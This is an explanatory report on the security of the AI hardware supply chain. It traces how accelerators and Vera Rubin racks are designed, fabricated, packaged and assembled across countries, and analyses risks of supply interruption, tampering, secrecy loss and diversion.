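# Security of the AI hardware supply chain and the effects of its global distribution

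## What the AI hardware supply chain is and what must be protected

The AI hardware supply chain is the sequence of companies, factories and shipments that turns silicon into the computers on which developers train and run frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the chain design chips, fabricate them, package them, build them into servers, resell the servers, or install and run them in data centres. Few firms do more than one or two of these jobs, and they work in many countries. AI developers and governments that depend on these computers therefore rely on work that others do elsewhere and that they mostly do not see.

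### From wafer to data centre

The central product is the AI accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most of the arithmetic in an AI model consists of multiplications and additions that can be done at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines accelerators as particularly efficient at such parallel work. An ordinary central processor (CPU) is far slower at this work.

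Manufacture starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon typically 300 millimetres across. A foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others, builds circuits on the wafer in layers. Taiwan's TSMC is the leading foundry. The wafer is then cut into rectangles of finished circuitry called dies.

A processor die can work only as fast as data reaches it, and ordinary memory is too slow to keep up. *Chips on chips*, Silicon Almanac's illustrated guide to chip packaging, compares memory to a motorway. A standard memory module has 64 lanes. One stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a pile of memory dies wired vertically through the silicon, has 2,048 lanes in its current version, HBM4. Data moves at about the same speed in each lane, so the stack delivers roughly 40 times as much. No circuit board can carry that many wires to a chip, so the memory has to sit less than a tenth of a millimetre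 from the processor, on a slab of silicon wiring called an interposer. Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM into a single unit, the accelerator.

An accelerator is assembled from parts made by different companies. Nvidia counts 12 chips in one of its current Rubin GPUs. Eight of them are HBM4 stacks, which come from memory companies such as SK hynix and Samsung.

Assembly firms then mount accelerators on boards with CPUs, networking, power and cooling to make servers. Nvidia's main product is now a rack of servers. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack links 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs, and holds 1,296 Nvidia and HBM4 chips in total. The research group Epoch AI concluded from a 2023 estimate that firms such as Dell and Supermicro, rather than Nvidia, assemble or sell most of the servers that carry Nvidia's chips.

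Many parts of a server run firmware, which is low-level software stored on each part to start and control it. One such part is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets operators manage the server remotely. Someone who modifies the firmware can change what the server does without modifying its AI software.

All this equipment is used to compute with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a server that holds them is worth attacking largely regardless of its price.

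### Why the numbers are so large, and how to count them

A single accelerator cannot hold a large model. A model with a trillion weights, a size Nvidia uses in its own performance comparisons, fills 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model would take 13 of them, or four Rubin GPUs with 288 gigabytes each. Training is much more demanding because the computer must adjust the weights repeatedly against an enormous body of data, and developers finish within months only by splitting the work among many thousands of chips. Serving users also takes a lot of compute (processing capacity). OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it used about half its compute to serve them and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*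 (2026).

Chips differ so much in power that a bare count of them means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e: one unit is the compute of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, converts other chips like this:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's dense 8-bit operations per second)

"8-bit" refers to how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. "Dense" means the speed is given without sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed when the model's numbers contain zeros in a regular pattern. Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, but according to a footnote, that figure assumes sparsity. The dense figure is half that, 1,979 trillion. A Rubin GPU performs 17,500 trillion dense operations per second, about 8.8 times as many, so one Rubin GPU is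 about 8.8 H100e and a rack of 72 is about 637. Using the H100's sparse figure in this calculation would wrongly halve both results.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million (90% range 1.25 to 2.19 million) at the end of 2025. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia disclosed that it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) converted this to 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 HBM4 stacks in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. That is about 637,000 H100e a month, slightly more than Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

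Comparing chips by 8-bit operations per second has limits. Epoch AI says the choice of 8-bit numbers rarely affects the comparison, since chips usually run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Rubin is an exception because it is 8.8 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit arithmetic but only about four times as fast on dense 16-bit arithmetic. Operations per second also leave out memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

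H100e also doesn't measure how many physical objects somebody has to guard. About 2,700 Vera Rubin racks could provide as much compute as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. As chips improve, a given amount of compute requires less hardware, which makes it easier to watch but also easier to hide and move.

### Four meanings of security

Securing the AI hardware supply chain can mean any of four things: keeping supply going, ensuring that hardware is what it is supposed to be, keeping designs and process secrets private, and ensuring that chips reach only permitted users. These aims should be considered separately because the adversaries differ and a measure that serves one aim may do nothing for another.

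Continuity of supply is the oldest concern and the only one that can arise without an adversary, since an earthquake or a fire can stop a factory. Deliberate threats come mainly from states. A government can blockade a port, bomb a plant or refuse to license an export to slow a rival or gain leverage.

Integrity means that a chip or server does what its specification says and nothing else. An attacker could break it with a hardware Trojan (a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuitry), altered firmware or an extra component on a board. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that a Trojan in an accelerator could be used to corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or extract information. They add that attackers may want something subtler than theft, such as slower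 performance, a flood of false alarms or a loss of accuracy. Their evidence on hardware comes from academic research, not from attacks found in working data centres, so it suggests that such attacks are possible but gives little indication of how common they are. The most likely attacker is an intelligence service, because the work is slow and expensive and brings in no money.

Secrecy means protecting both the design of a chip and the process for making it. A rival firm, or a state that wants its own chip industry, can save years by stealing either. The most important threat to secrecy is an insider, such as an engineer with legitimate access who sells files, takes them to a new employer, or gives them to a foreign government for money or out of loyalty or fear. Even in a well-run project, many people have access. Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, but Epoch AI notes that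 Broadcom, a chip designer, handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. At least three companies therefore hold part of the knowledge before the first chip is made. A stolen design also helps a saboteur, because it shows where a Trojan would fit.

Controlling who receives the chips is the newest of the aims and is mostly a government one. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a destination, user or use that its sale did not authorise. The final buyer may be a company or state that cannot get chips lawfully, and the intermediaries are usually criminal resellers seeking a profit. The sums are large. Figures from Nvidia's chief executive imply a price of about $25,000 for each chip of the H100's generation, and Apple reportedly paid $3.7 million or more for a single rack of the next generation. Hiding a diversion behind a shell company costs very little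 by comparison, and investigators may need years to expose it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the price of a shell company at a few thousand dollars and the time to set one up at hours or days.

These adversaries respond to different pressures. A reseller gives up when the risk outweighs the profit, while an intelligence service may continue at a loss for a decade. A compromised supplier may have no hostile aim and may not know that someone has broken into its network or recruited one of its staff. The altered part passes the customer's checks because the supplier has a reputation for honesty. Vetting the company would not help much, so the customer would have to examine the part.

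The aims also conflict. Adding a second manufacturer makes supply more reliable but gives more people access to the design. A buyer who wants to verify a chip thoroughly needs details that the designer would rather keep secret. CNAS recommends building mechanisms into chips that would reveal what country they are in or limit their use, which would help against diversion. But it also points to the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device that had a built-in back door for government officials and severe security flaws. An attacker can try to take over any control that one party can operate remotely.

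### Concentration and dispersal

A few plants in a few countries carry out the hardest steps of production, and this concentration creates a tension behind all four aims. Governments with authority over those plants, or over the tools inside them, can decide who gets advanced accelerators, and they have few sites to inspect and protect. But each plant is also a single point of failure. If one stops, there may be no other plant that can fill its orders, and a Trojan inserted there could reach customers worldwide.

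Spreading production out reduces that danger, but each additional factory, assembler, distributor and data centre gives someone another opportunity to alter a machine or send it to the wrong buyer. These businesses and facilities often operate under the laws of a country with other priorities.

The buyers of AI hardware are still fairly concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States. But they also report that the capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, so even if the American share holds, the amount arriving elsewhere doubles at the same pace. One Japanese project alone, which Nvidia is preparing with a company called Noetra, is to have 27,500 Rubin GPUs,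 or about 243,000 H100e. The hardware is also becoming more portable. Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn plan to sell a factory-assembled data centre in a shippable container, with seven Vera Rubin racks that provide nearly 4,500 H100e.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. The firm whose model weights are at risk is therefore often not the firm that chose the supplier, received the delivery or maintains the firmware.

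Governments that exploit concentration in the supply chain may also reduce it. US licensing rules cover chips made abroad if they contain American components or were made with American tools or software. CNAS argues that rules this broad give foreign firms a reason to remove American suppliers from their supply chains, which would leave Washington with less leverage later. The argument is plausible, but foreign firms also have a strong reason to stay, because the best accelerators are still American designs.

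What counts as a security problem also depends on whose rules apply. A chip that reaches China through a Malaysian shell company may break American law but no Chinese law. The American rules themselves depend more on where a chip is located than on its user's nationality. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates include chips physically moved into China but exclude those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, a practice US rules generally allow. From China's perspective, American export controls are themselves an interruption of supply. A feature that let the seller switch off an exported chip would be a safeguard to the government that required it, but the buyer would have good reason to treat it as a Trojan.

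## How an AI server is made and where each step happens

Nvidia designs the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and sells it under its own name, but other companies build it. Nvidia states in its *2026 Annual Report* that it does not assemble, test or package its products and depends on foundries for its wafers. Nvidia (2026) counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries in the supply chain for the Vera Rubin platform, with 150 partner companies in Taiwan alone. One rack has 1.3 million components, according to Domino Theory's *World's Best Supply Chain*. Many are ordinary items, such as capacitors and connectors, that plenty of firms can supply. A few parts and machines come from only one to three firms worldwide, and these matter most for security.

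### Designing the chips

A chip starts as a list of requirements. Engineers turn the list into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and design software turns the model into a physical layout of transistors and wires. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), designers can license ready-made circuit blocks, called IP cores, from specialist vendors. They also work from a process design kit, the foundry's set of files with the rules for one of its manufacturing processes. Before production, they simulate the chip, scan the design for errors and prove mathematically that parts of the logic are correct. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. The finished design goes to the foundry as a set of layout files.

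The process design kit ties a design to one foundry's methods, so a company moving a chip to another foundry has to redo much of the physical layout and test it again.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate design software. The first two are American, and Siemens EDA is an American business with a German owner. Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain* points out that the chain therefore begins with American or European products, although most people think of it as Asian. Nvidia designed the cores of the rack's CPU itself but licenses the instruction set from Arm, a British company.

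Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform has seven main types of chip, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, so the company goes through the design process seven times. Nvidia is based in California but has about 42,000 employees in 38 countries, 31,000 of them in research and development, and many of its networking chips come from Mellanox, an Israeli company it bought in 2020. Some of the design work is therefore done outside the United States. Nvidia is well ahead of other AI chip designers. According to Epoch AI, it accounts for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use.

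### Fabricating the wafers

The foundry needs the layout files, blank silicon wafers, chemicals, gases and some very expensive machines. Specialists first turn the layout into photomasks, which work like stencils. Workers and robots at the foundry then build the chip one layer at a time:

1. A machine deposits a layer of material on the wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical.
2. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the photomask, which prints the pattern on the coating.
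3. Chemicals wash away part of the coating and leave gaps.
4. An etching machine removes the material under the gaps.
5. Other machines implant atoms that change the silicon's electrical properties, polish the surface and clean it.

The foundry repeats the cycle until the transistors are complete and then builds the metal wiring in much the same way. IAPS counts hundreds of steps in all. The finished wafer holds many copies of the same die, some of them defective.

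The foundry uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest patterns, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. The largest sellers of blank wafers are two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco.

TSMC fabricates the rack's GPUs with its "3-nanometre" process, a name that refers to a generation of technology, not a measurement of anything on the chip. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to calculations by the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global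 Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC's share at 73% in the first quarter.

These percentages understate how much AI developers depend on TSMC, because foundry revenue also includes sales of simple chips for televisions and laptops. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan.

### Memory, packaging and testing

At the bottom of each HBM stack, a base die connects the memory dies to the processor. The memory dies are DRAM, which computers also use for their working data. Nvidia buys memory from SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Washinmura's *Jensen Huang* (2026), a news digest of the Nvidia chief executive's June speech in Taipei, reports that all three supply HBM4 for Vera Rubin.

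Counterpoint calculated that SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). (The shares total 101% because of rounding.) Samsung had only 21% a quarter earlier, and it may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein used South Korean export statistics, not company accounts, so the order could be wrong.

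A swing of 12 percentage points in three months shows that buyers can shift between HBM makers fairly quickly, which they cannot do with foundries. One cause of the swing was trouble at SK hynix. TrendForce reported in June that the company had problems aligning HBM4's data signals, which delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter.

A fourth supplier is much harder to find. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron also had 87% of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Taiwan's smaller memory firms were growing by selling older types of DRAM that those three had neglected.

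The memory makers also depend on the foundries more than the percentages suggest. HBM4's base die is a logic chip, so making it requires a foundry's methods. Samsung makes the die in its own 4-nanometre process (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). SK hynix arranged in 2024 for TSMC to make its base dies. A stoppage at TSMC could therefore delay some Korean memory as well as the processors.

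Next, a packaging plant joins the memory to the processor. TSMC's method is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The plant mounts the processor dies and the HBM stacks on an interposer, then fixes the interposer to a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board that connects the package to the rest of the server.

Testing before assembly is important because each package has so many parts. If each of the 12 chips in a Rubin GPU had a 95% chance of being sound and surviving the process, only 54% of the packages (0.95¹²) would work. At 99%, the figure would be 89%. One bad die can ruin eight good and expensive memory stacks, so testers check the dies first. After packaging, they test the whole unit again and run it at extreme temperatures and voltages to make weak parts fail early, a procedure called burn-in.

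Nvidia lists its main chip partners in Taiwan as TSMC, SPIL, Kinsus, KYEC and UMTC (Unimicron). SPIL packages and tests chips, KYEC tests them, and Kinsus and Unimicron make substrates and circuit boards. In November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and with Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea to get more substrates. The tests at this stage are meant to find manufacturing faults. They are a poor defence against a deliberate change, since a saboteur would design it to pass them.

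### Boards, racks and the data centre

Contract manufacturers solder the finished GPUs to circuit boards, along with CPUs, memory, power components and management chips. Each board has more than 18,000 components, according to Domino Theory. Workers put the boards into trays, slide the trays into a rack, add networking, power and liquid cooling, load firmware and test the result. Nvidia has removed the cables, hoses and fans from inside the compute tray, which cut assembly time for one tray from hours to a minute. This change should also make final assembly easier to move to another country, because the work needs fewer skilled workers.

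Hon Hai, a Taiwanese company better known as Foxconn, is the largest of these manufacturers. In 2025 it estimated its share of the AI server market at about 40%. Its main rivals, Quanta and Wistron, are also Taiwanese. Nvidia lists 29 companies producing Vera Rubin systems, software and storage, so customers have more choice at this step than at any earlier one.

A large cloud company can order racks directly from a contract manufacturer. Other buyers go through a server brand such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro or the Chinese company Lenovo, or through a distributor or system integrator. In the *Business* chapter of its annual report, Nvidia lists all these types of firm among its direct customers.

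At the data centre, technicians connect the rack to power, cooling and a network, then check that everything runs. New equipment can take a long time to get working. CoreWeave, the first AI cloud company to start up and validate a Vera Rubin rack, spent months on it with Nvidia's engineers, though later installations go faster. 박 reports that the containerised data centre from Nvidia and Foxconn would cut construction from about six months to as little as 14 days on a prepared site.

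The table lists the steps. An alternative is another firm that already does the same job in volume, so the last column is a judgement.

| Step | Leading firms and latest shares | Main countries | Realistic alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (over 66% of AI compute in use, late 2025) | United States | 3: AMD, Google, Amazon |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | 2 |
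| EUV lithography machines | ASML (the only maker) | Netherlands | 0 |
| Other fabrication tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | 1 to 3, depending on the tool |
| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers | Japan, Taiwan | 3 or more |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC (72.5% of foundry revenue, Q2 2026) | Taiwan | 2 after a redesign: Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (Q2 2026) | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | 2 |
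| Advanced packaging | TSMC, SPIL | Taiwan | 2 for part of the work: Amkor, Intel |
| Substrates | Unimicron, Kinsus, Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Taiwan, Japan, South Korea | 3 or more |
| Chip testing | KYEC, SPIL | Taiwan | 2 or more |
| Boards and racks | Foxconn (about 40% by its own account, 2025), Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | 5 or more |
| Sale to the user | Dell, HPE, Supermicro, Lenovo | United States, China | 5 or more |
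| Data centre | Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius | United States, Europe | 5 or more |

Chip designers can't always use an alternative production line, even when one exists. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reports that AI processors kept TSMC's 3-nanometre and its 4- and 5-nanometre lines full in the second quarter of 2026. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as the binding constraint on new AI compute this year and notes that new capacity takes years to build. Counterpoint reports that Samsung is still working mainly on the yield of its newest process, which is the share of dies without defects.

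### Counting the borders

Nvidia does not publish the route of individual racks, but the usual suppliers make it possible to reconstruct a plausible one. Nebius, a European cloud company, received its first Vera Rubin rack at a site in Finland in July 2026. Suppose that such a rack used Japanese wafers and memory from SK hynix, and that Foxconn built it in Taiwan. Its main parts would cross a border five times:

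1. Nvidia sends the layout files from the United States to Taiwan.
2. A wafer maker ships blank silicon from Japan to Taiwan.
3. TSMC ships base dies from Taiwan to South Korea.
4. SK hynix ships finished memory stacks from South Korea to Taiwan.
5. Foxconn ships the rack from Taiwan to Finland.

Four of the crossings are physical. Using Samsung's memory would reduce that to three, since Samsung makes its own base die. Routing an American customer's rack through a Mexican assembly plant would add one crossing compared with shipping it directly to the United States. Counting every capacitor and connector would give a far higher number, but nobody outside the supply chain has the information to count them.

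At least eight companies would handle the hardware on this route: the wafer maker, TSMC, SK hynix, a substrate maker such as Kinsus, a testing company such as KYEC, Foxconn, a freight carrier and Nebius. Nvidia would not have to handle it. If the customer bought through Dell or a distributor, the total would be nine or ten.

HBM may also take other routes. South Korean export figures show that 22% of the country's HBM exports went to Malaysia in September 2026, and Bernstein thinks much of this came from SK hynix. HBM has little use until someone joins it to a processor, so packaging work in Malaysia is a likely explanation, although the figures do not identify the buyers.

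Governments can also add crossings. In February 2026 the United States licensed Nvidia to sell small numbers of H200 chips to certain customers in China, on condition that the chips are first inspected in the United States. The chips therefore have to cross the Pacific twice, and they incur a 25% import tariff when they enter the United States. When Nvidia filed its annual report later that month, it had earned nothing from the licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

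### Where the factories are now

Newly announced plants may not be producing yet. In early 2026, Nvidia described its supply chain as "mainly concentrated in Asia" and said it was expanding into the United States and Latin America.

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, including its newest, 2-nanometre generation, which first brought in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Its first plant in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. Blackwell is the GPU generation before Rubin. But Rubin needs the 3-nanometre process, which TSMC planned to start in Arizona in 2027. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, makes older types of chip, and its plant in Dresden, Germany, was still under construction at the end of 2025.

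At the end of 2025 TSMC had no advanced packaging plant outside Taiwan, so accelerator dies made in Arizona had to be sent to Taiwan to be joined to their memory. The American packaging company Amkor was building a plant in Arizona but did not expect to start production until 2028.

Samsung has its most advanced foundry lines in South Korea and has made older generations of chips in Austin, Texas, for many years. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla for its newer plant in Taylor, Texas, but the plant was not yet in volume production at the end of that year. Intel began making chips with its most advanced process in Arizona in late 2025 and also has plants in Oregon, Ireland and Israel. It uses its plants mainly to make its own processors. Intel has postponed its planned factories in Ohio to 2030 or later.

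Around four-fifths of the world's HBM, by revenue, comes from three adjoining provinces of South Korea. Samsung packages its stacks in South Chungcheong, and SK hynix produces its HBM in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. Micron is American but has made its HBM mostly in Taiwan and Japan. SK hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, and Micron is building memory plants in Idaho.

Server assembly has moved to North America more than the other steps have. Foxconn had AI server plants in Mexico by 2025, and Quanta had them in California and Tennessee. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that Foxconn would build its machines in Houston and Wistron would build them in Fort Worth, with volume production to follow in 12 to 15 months. Assembly of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems is still centred in Taiwan, where the company says more than a million rack components come together from 25 factory sites. Assembling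 servers in the United States shortens the final shipment and puts final assembly under American law, but it does not change where the chips come from.

### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips depend on the same suppliers as Nvidia's GPUs for the hardest steps. TSMC fabricates them, the same three companies supply the memory, and ASML's machines print the patterns. The differences are in chip design and server production. Google relies on Broadcom to do the physical design and place the orders. Amazon's chips come from Annapurna Labs, an Israeli firm it bought in 2015, which has used the American company Marvell and Taiwan's Alchip for parts of the work. Google and Amazon both design their own servers and have contract manufacturers build them.

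Most of these chips then go straight into data centres that Google or Amazon runs, without passing through a distributor. IAPS noted that Google rented out its TPUs and did not sell them. This kept the supply chain short and gave outsiders few chances to divert a chip. But in December 2025 Broadcom disclosed that it was selling complete racks of TPUs to Anthropic.

Anthropic runs its models on all three families of chip. The other two would be a real alternative to Nvidia's if Nvidia had a design flaw or a dispute with a customer, but they would help much less if TSMC stopped production.

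Huawei's Ascend chips take a different route through most of the supply chain. Huawei designs the chips in-house, SMIC fabricates them, and packaging and server assembly take place in China. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses older lithography equipment that needs more steps to produce similar patterns. By 2023, the Chinese government had made domestic AI chips a national priority and put many billions of dollars into the effort (Grunewald and Phenicie, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, 2023).

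The separation is incomplete. SMIC's older lithography machines also come largely from ASML. Ascend chips have used Korean HBM, which the United States restricted in December 2024, and some earlier dies came from TSMC through an intermediary. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would put its own HBM into new Ascend chips from 2026. SMIC's growing market share is weak evidence of how many Ascend chips it can make. 蘇 attributes SMIC's 20% growth in the second quarter of 2026 to consumer electronics, memory, networking and chips that support AI processors, and does not mention accelerators.

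### Who can see what

No company has a complete record of any one rack. Nvidia comes closest, since it wrote the designs, approves the main suppliers and knows which firm bought each finished product from it. Its knowledge of the materials and components is limited, because its suppliers buy most of the raw materials and its subcontractors help to choose and buy components. Nvidia warns investors about the risk of suppliers, or their suppliers, "making changes to their products without our qualification", which means a part could change without Nvidia having tested the new version.

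TSMC can trace a die back to its wafer and through each machine that processed it. It knows who placed the order but not necessarily who will use the chip. A memory maker has similar records for its stacks, but they end when the stacks reach the packaging plant. Foxconn or Quanta knows which components went onto a board and what firmware its staff loaded, but it has to trust its suppliers about what is inside each chip. Different companies hold these records, mostly as trade secrets, and the customer has no general right to see them.

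After the first sale, Nvidia knows less about where its products are. If a cloud company buys racks directly from the manufacturer and installs them in its own buildings, two or three parties can account for every machine. But when a server brand sells through a distributor and a reseller, each seller may know only the next buyer. Nvidia acknowledges that people resell its products on an unauthorised grey market and that this makes demand hard to forecast. It discusses this mainly in connection with gaming GPUs and cryptocurrency, but it loses track of resold data-centre GPUs in the same way.

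Each government's customs officers see only the shipments that cross its own border. When a rack goes from Taiwan to Finland, officers in both countries have a declaration for it. American customs officers may have no record, because a chip designed in California can go from a Taiwanese factory to a European data centre without entering the United States. American officials then depend on licence applications, where the rules require them, and on what companies report.

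The data-centre operator can count the racks, read the serial numbers and open the trays, but it has only the seller's word for most of what happened before the equipment arrived. A developer that rents the equipment usually can't make even these checks, because it uses the computers remotely and may never enter the building.

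## How supply can be interrupted

An accelerator needs processor dies, memory stacks, a package and a board, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The step with the least capacity therefore limits the output of the whole chain. The trade calls a part whose absence halts production a "golden screw" (Bloomberg Economics, 2026). Chipmaking has many of them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures of more than 1,000 process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals.

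Customers would not notice most stoppages immediately, because months of work are already under way. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make the processor dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before. If TSMC's wafer lines stopped and everything else carried on, accelerators would keep shipping for nearly four months, or for about two if only its packaging lines stopped. Shipments would lag by as long after a restart if the foundry had lost its unfinished wafers and had to begin again. A blockade of Taiwan would cut supply much sooner, because finished chips could not leave the island.

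### Why a lost supplier takes years to replace

TSMC's chief executive said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chip technology, build the capacity and reach high volume. A rival that already has a suitable process can skip the development but still needs a factory. TSMC's first production module in Arizona took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, compared with about two in Taiwan, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) points out that existing factories could not simply take over, because they would have no free capacity and customers would need time to rework their designs for a different process.

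Losing ASML would reduce supply more slowly. The EUV machines already in factories would keep running for as long as engineers could get spare parts, so the loss would first limit new capacity. But no other company sells EUV machines, and ASML worked on the technology for about two decades before chipmakers used it in volume in 2019. Using older lithography machines instead, as SMIC does, is much slower and more expensive, according to Deloitte.

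HBM buyers have more options, because they can move orders among the three makers within months if those makers have spare capacity. A new maker would need a plant, a reliable way of stacking dies, and its customers' approval. Even SK hynix, an established maker, does not expect to start production until 2028 at the Indiana packaging plant it announced in 2024.

### The risk of a chain with six single sources

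Suppose that six steps each depend on one supplier, and that each supplier has a 2% chance per year of a long stoppage. (The 2% is an illustration, not an estimate.) If the risks are independent, all six suppliers get through a year with a probability of 0.98⁶, or 88.6%. So:

chance of at least one long stoppage in a year = 1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%

Over five years the chance is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. So a chain of suppliers can be rather unsafe even if each one looks quite safe.

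The calculation is wrong if several steps are in Taiwan, because one event could stop them all. Suppose four of the six are there, and 1.5 percentage points of each of those suppliers' 2% annual risk come from a shared threat such as a blockade. The chance of at least one stoppage in a year falls to about 7%, because the four risks overlap. But the chance that all four suppliers stop in the same year rises from about one in six million to one in 67. That stoppage would also be much worse, because customers would have to replace four suppliers at once.

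Location matters just as much for a second supplier. If two factories each have an independent 2% yearly risk of stopping, the probability that both stop in the same year is only 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If both are in Taiwan and share the 1.5% risk, the probability is about 1.5%. The second supplier also needs enough spare capacity to meet the whole demand. SK hynix had half of all HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Samsung and Micron could not double their output to replace it. A perfect second source at one of the six steps would reduce the chain's yearly risk only from 11.4% to 9.6%.

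### Earthquakes, power, water and gases

Natural hazards have so far disrupted TSMC's production for only days or weeks. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake on April 3, 2024, the company had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake on January 21, 2025 was more expensive, but TSMC's loss of about NT$5.3 billion after insurance was less than 1% of its revenue for the quarter. TSMC's main wafer factories are in three separate areas of Taiwan, which limits the damage one earthquake can do. Packaging may be more exposed, because the 2025 earthquake struck Chiayi County, where TSMC is building an advanced packaging base that *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes as one of the world's largest.

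Power cuts can do lasting damage because they ruin wafers in progress and force engineers to restart and recalibrate the machines. In February 2021 a winter storm shut down Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, which then needed about six weeks to return to normal. Taiwan is particularly vulnerable to power cuts because it imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. Water shortages have been easier to manage. During the 2021 drought, Taiwan's worst in more than 50 years, the government stopped irrigating some farmland, TSMC brought in water by lorry, and its factories kept running.

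The evidence on gases is also fairly reassuring. Two Ukrainian companies that made about half of the world's chip-grade neon stopped work after Russia invaded in 2022, but chipmakers drew on stocks and found other suppliers. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 was a broader test because it cut off oil, gas and industrial chemicals, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026). Taiwan had been buying a large share of its gas from Qatar, on the far side of the strait. TSMC's revenue still rose 12% in the second quarter. It rose another 16% in the third, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). Revenue is an imperfect measure of production, but a serious loss of wafers would probably have reduced it by then.

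### Restrictions by governments

A government can interrupt supply without damaging anything. The United States restricted sales of chip design software to China in 2025 and lifted the restrictions that July. China's strongest means of doing the same is its control over minerals.

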